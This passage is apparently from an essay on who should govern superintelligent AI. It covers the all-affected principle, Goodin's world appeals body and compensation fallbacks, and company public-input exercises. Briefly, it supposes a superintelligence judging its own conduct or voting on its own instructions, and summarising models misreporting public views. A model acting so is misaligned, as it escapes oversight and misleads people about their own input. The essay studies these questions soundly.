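AI systems might one day have a claim to a vote too. According to Bowman, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg think AI systems would need both agency and patiency (roughly, having interests that matter for their own sake), and that it is uncertain whether they will ever have both. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital voters could copy themselves. A society would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people gain votes by paying for copies.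 Dividing a voter's single vote among all its copies could limit the damage, but each copy would then have less than an equal vote.

### Who should choose an AI system's values

Bostrom and colleagues want AI governance to consider all kinds of beings whose interests AI may affect. For people exposed to the risks, they emphasise a share of the benefits more than a vote. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she also get part of the benefit if things turn out well. This gives her a substantial claim, and she is too young to vote anyway. But her parents might think no benefit could justify the risk, and a promised share gives them no way to refuse that risk.

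Steingrüber and Baum compare leaving the choice of an AI system's guiding values to moral experts with leaving it to the people affected. Developers can't simply adopt the correct values, because nobody can prove which ones are correct, and people disagree even about whether there are correct answers. Supporters of the second, democratic approach hope that a fair procedure can justify the choice where moral theory can't.

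Some arguments for the democratic approach have little to do with being affected. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 10,001 voters each have an independent 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But voters with nothing at stake would do just as well, and Steingrüber and Baum note that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. Affected people may know better what is good for them, but developers could learn this by listening to them, without giving them a vote.

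Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that developers may coerce people by building in values those people reject. To defend a democratic choice on this basis, supporters must show that an AI system's values can coerce its users, that this coercion would be wrong unless justified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent the wrong another way. Even where people have only one system to use, so that the coercion is clear, it is hard to show that a vote would justify it. Any procedure rests on assumptions that some people may reasonably reject, such as the assumption that votes should be equal, and the values everyone can agree on may be too few to guide a system. Steingrüber and Baum therefore favour combining expert judgement with public participation, at least for some uses, and adding safeguards against monopoly.

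William Chan, in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026), considers whether outsiders should have as much say as employees in how a company develops and oversees its AI. He discusses four possible grounds for including someone: that the decisions affect her, that she shares an identity with the group, that she is subject to its authority, and that including her would have good effects. Chan thinks that outsiders usually meet only the first, which justifies giving them a modest voice, such as the chance to test a product before its release. Employees have a stronger claim, partly because they may have to follow their managers' orders or lose their income.

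Chan's view that outsiders should have only a modest voice seems right for most of what AI companies do now. It concerns power within a company, and he separately supports more control of technology companies by democratic states. But his reasons for it would be much weaker if a company's system came to govern everyone. Outsiders would then be subject to the system's authority too, and unlike employees who dislike their managers, they couldn't escape it by changing jobs.

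## Whether a worldwide vote is feasible, and what follows if it is not

Even if towns keep control of their trams and parks, a global demos would have to vote on the superintelligence's mandate, and nobody has ever held a worldwide vote. Goodin granted in 2007 that many people would call a vote for everyone on everything "wildly impractical". In *Democratically Binding*, he mentions obstacles such as the separate electorates of sovereign states and the different languages people speak. He adds that trying to build a global democracy might be morally undesirable for now, because people's sympathy for others is so limited.

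These obstacles are much worse for a whole system of government than for a single vote. India's general elections have more than 900 million registered voters, over a tenth of humanity, so one worldwide ballot on a short question seems possible, though very expensive. Governing this way would mean holding worldwide ballots on thousands of questions a year, which does not seem possible.

### A world appeals body and a compensation law

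Goodin offered two fallbacks, which Koenig-Archibugi describes as his second-best and third-best solutions. The second-best would keep existing states and add a limited world government specialising in appeals from people affected by states in which they have no vote. The third-best would be a system of international law that obliges states to compensate people whose interests they have affected without giving them a say in the decision.

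In the Barsebäck case, the second-best arrangement would have let the people of Copenhagen challenge the nuclear plant's location before a world body. Under the third-best, Sweden could have built the plant where it liked but would have had to compensate them for any harm. Neither would have given them a vote, which may be why an appeals body could attract people who reject Goodin's worldwide electorate. Lagerspetz, one of his sharper critics, still thinks that anyone whose life a decision significantly affects has at least a presumptive right to be heard, which may include a right to appeal or to demand reconsideration.

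Suppose a superintelligence defers only to American voters and diverts a river, which dries up farms in Mexico. A world appeals body could handle this fairly well. It could hear the farmers, compare their losses with the gains across the border, and order the system to stop. But suppose the system plans to cool the planet by one degree. About 96 per cent of the people affected would be outsiders, and if one in 10,000 of them appealed, there would be nearly 770,000 cases. Some appellants would want less cooling and others more. To settle these appeals, the judges would have to choose a temperature for the whole world, so a few dozen people would make the decision that the all-affected principle gives to everyone.

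Appeals also take time. A nuclear plant takes years to build, which leaves time for a hearing, but a superintelligence might carry out some of its plans within hours. The appeals body would need the power to suspend those plans until it had ruled, and the superintelligence would have to obey. If the judges relied on the superintelligence to sort through the cases, it would be helping to judge its own conduct.

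Compensation is simpler, and for ordinary losses a superintelligence might administer it better than any court. If it can predict that a tariff will ruin the farmers in a particular valley in Peru, it can send them money before their income falls. This works because the loss is limited, money can largely replace it, and other people are better off and can pay.

None of that holds for a universal disaster. If a mistake by the system cost every person 1,000 dollars, full compensation would come to 8 trillion dollars. Hardly any developer could pay that, and if a worldwide tax funded it, the average person would pay as much as they received. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses, such as an island that disappears under the sea, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

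One alternative is to pay people in advance for bearing a risk. Suppose the system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and people would accept an average of 10,000 dollars a year each to bear it. Paying everyone would cost 80 trillion dollars a year, a large part of what the world economy now produces. A system that made the world much richer might cover that. But taking a payment counts as accepting a risk only if the person could have refused, and nobody could opt out of this risk alone. Somebody would have to set a single price for everyone, and that decision would itself affect everyone.

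In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) suggests a more gradual route. Britain's Reform Acts, which widened the right to vote, came late in the country's progress towards democracy. People had first limited the sovereign's arbitrary power and then made the sovereign answer to a small group, which grew. Goodin thinks the world could follow the same order, because once rulers answer to a group of people, that group almost never shrinks. On this model, a superintelligence might at first answer to a council of several governments, and a wider public might gain power over it later.

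The British example also shows how slowly the franchise can widen. Goodin, in his chapter for the volume edited by Fung and Gray, recalls that middle-class people who gained the vote in 1832 then wanted to conserve institutions they had earlier attacked. Women waited another 96 years to get the vote on the same terms as men. Governments that widened the franchise also needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave those people some bargaining power. A council with a superintelligence might need them much less, so the historical pattern is weak evidence that it would let more people in.

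### Comparing imperfect arrangements

To choose between these arrangements, people need a way to tell which comes closest to the ideal. Arrhenius treats the all-affected principle as an ideal that no procedure has to meet fully, and compares it to a criterion for being tall. We can't measure height perfectly, and some people are borderline cases, but it would be silly to give up the criterion for that reason. He also argues that everyone should ideally vote on what counts as being relevantly affected, a vote he considers impossible in practice but still worth approximating.

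As Lagerspetz objected, however, closeness to a democratic ideal can't be measured on a single scale as height can, so the next-largest group isn't automatically the second-best electorate. Even when a decision affects everyone, and every new voter therefore has a stake, enlarging the electorate can leave the people still outside it worse off. Suppose a coalition of countries with 100 million voters considers a plan to cool the planet, which would cause a drought in a country outside the coalition. They reject the plan by 55 million to 45 million, partly out of concern for that country. Then the coalition admits a new member with 20 million voters, of whom 18 million want cooling. The plan now passes by 63 million to 57 million, so the country with the most to lose gets the drought, even though more of the people affected have had a vote.

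Koenig-Archibugi answers that it is enough if we can use the principle to judge which of two real arrangements is further from the ideal, even if neither comes near it. He notes that Valentini and the economist Amartya Sen disagree about whether it is useful to describe a perfectly just society, but agree that people can usefully compare imperfect ones. He also borrows the philosopher Thomas Pogge's test of comparing existing institutions with their best feasible alternative. Koenig-Archibugi regards this reply as fairly straightforward and relies more on his argument about upstream and downstream decisions.

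His reply works when one option is much closer to the ideal than the other. A vote of 800 million people on a superintelligence's mandate is clearly closer than a decision by a company's ten directors. But suppose the alternative to the vote is a binding assembly of 1,000 people, chosen by lot from the whole world. The vote gives a tenth of humanity a direct say and everyone else none, while the lottery gives each person the same one in eight million chance of a seat. Koenig-Archibugi deliberately leaves open what form a say should take, so his version of the principle can't rank these two. People would have to decide whether taking part matters more than having the same chance as everyone else.

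### Consulting the world through AI models

AI could remove some of the practical obstacles. It can translate between most languages, explain a proposal at whatever length a person wants, and summarise far more answers than any human staff could read. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes using AI to consult hundreds of millions of people about AI itself. Companies would ask their users what they want from the technology, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

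Landemore would prefer a slower process of meetings in person but fears there may not be time for it, so she suggests three tiers. AI models would first collect people's views and draft a statement within months, showing where regions disagree. People would then discuss and revise it together online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft.

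Landemore reports about a billion monthly users each for ChatGPT and Meta AI, and more than 900 million for Google's Gemini. Even if nobody used more than one of them, that would be about 2.9 billion people, or 36 per cent of humanity. The other 64 per cent may want something different. If 60 per cent of users favoured a proposal but only 40 per cent of everyone else did, a consultation of users would show a majority for something that about 53 per cent of the world opposed. A random sample of a few thousand people worldwide would be more accurate and cost much less.

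Landemore accepts that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of scrapping the constitutions. This is a reasonable defence of a first draft that people can still change, but a poor one for a permanent mandate, because the people left out could not correct it later.

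She also worries about the models that would do the summarising. *The Economist* compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries, and found the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Some were more secular or individualist than any society on earth. A model like that might misreport what a religious village told it, and few villagers would see the summary. Landemore suggests having several models debate one another, which would leave a record of the positions they considered, but she admits a few companies would still control them all.

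### What public input has changed so far

AI developers have already tried asking the public on a smaller scale. Landemore lists several of their exercises:

| Exercise | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022, on harassment in virtual reality | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Views from small-group online discussions |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024, on generative AI | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Views on matters such as chatbots' openness with users |
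| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A model trained on principles the public had suggested |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototype methods for collecting public input |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude in 159 countries | Interviews about how people use AI and what they hope for |

The 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, had the clearest effect on a model. In some areas, the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers than the one trained on Anthropic's own. But the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, objects that the public's principles guided only part of the training and that the organisers took the rest of the development process as given. It also thinks participants had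 too little background to make useful suggestions, citing entries such as "AI should be more convenient". Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public.

OpenAI's programme was only advisory, and the Odyssean Institute found it disconnected from the company's main decisions about releasing models. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. The interviews with Claude users covered by far the most countries, but the 81,000 people interviewed were only about one in 100,000 of the world's population, and all of them had already chosen to use Claude.

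Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, has collected views from people in 70 countries. Siddarth (2025), in *AI + Democracy*, reports that 43 per cent would use AI for emotional support and 25 per cent accept romantic relationships with it, while religious people are strongly opposed. Siddarth concludes that different places may need different policies. Asking people can also uncover harms that developers would miss. For instance, India restricts ultrasound because some families abort girls, and Siddarth says language models have made it easy to get around the law.

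But Siddarth doubts that public input does much to limit power, because the people who give it usually have no leverage. The project's exercises were voluntary, and nothing forced anyone to act on the results. Siddarth would also like people to have personal AI agents that could negotiate for them, so that anyone subject to automated decision-making could take an active part in it. Such an agent might one day vote on behalf of the bus driver in Lagos on decisions she has no time to study. If it judged her wishes correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would still cast 10,000 wrong votes in a million. And if the agent ran on the superintelligence it was supposed to control, the superintelligence would be voting on its own instructions.

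### Public buy-in, consultation and decision

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It doesn't specify which public, how large a majority would count as strong, or who would measure the buy-in.

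Whether the condition is met could easily depend on which public is asked. If 70 per cent of Americans and 30 per cent of everyone else supported building a superintelligence, an American poll would show strong buy-in, but worldwide support would be only about 32 per cent. Still, the signatories ask for more than consultation, because the ban would stay in place until the public agreed. The public would have something close to a veto, provided governments enforced the ban and didn't treat a favourable opinion poll as sufficient.

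Landemore would consult more people but give them less power. She expects her global constitution to have the same kind of influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. She would add penalties for refusing to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from preferential access to chips. These might influence a government that needs chips, but they would have much less effect on a company that already had a superintelligence.

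A consultation would become a decision only if the company had to accept the result even when it disagreed. If three billion people answered and 70 per cent said that nobody should build a superintelligence, a company that was only consulting them could still build one. A binding vote would also need a reliable electoral roll, because one person can open several accounts, and a secret ballot, because some governments would punish people for how they voted. AI doesn't remove the political obstacle that Goodin mentioned, since states and companies would still have to give up power they already hold.

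A superintelligence built to defer could make the result of a worldwide vote binding in a way that the Universal Declaration never was. Its developers could write the result into its mandate, and as long as the system kept to that mandate, it would carry out the result without waiting for a court. But the developers would have to commit to doing this before the votes were counted, and give up the power to change the mandate on their own afterwards.
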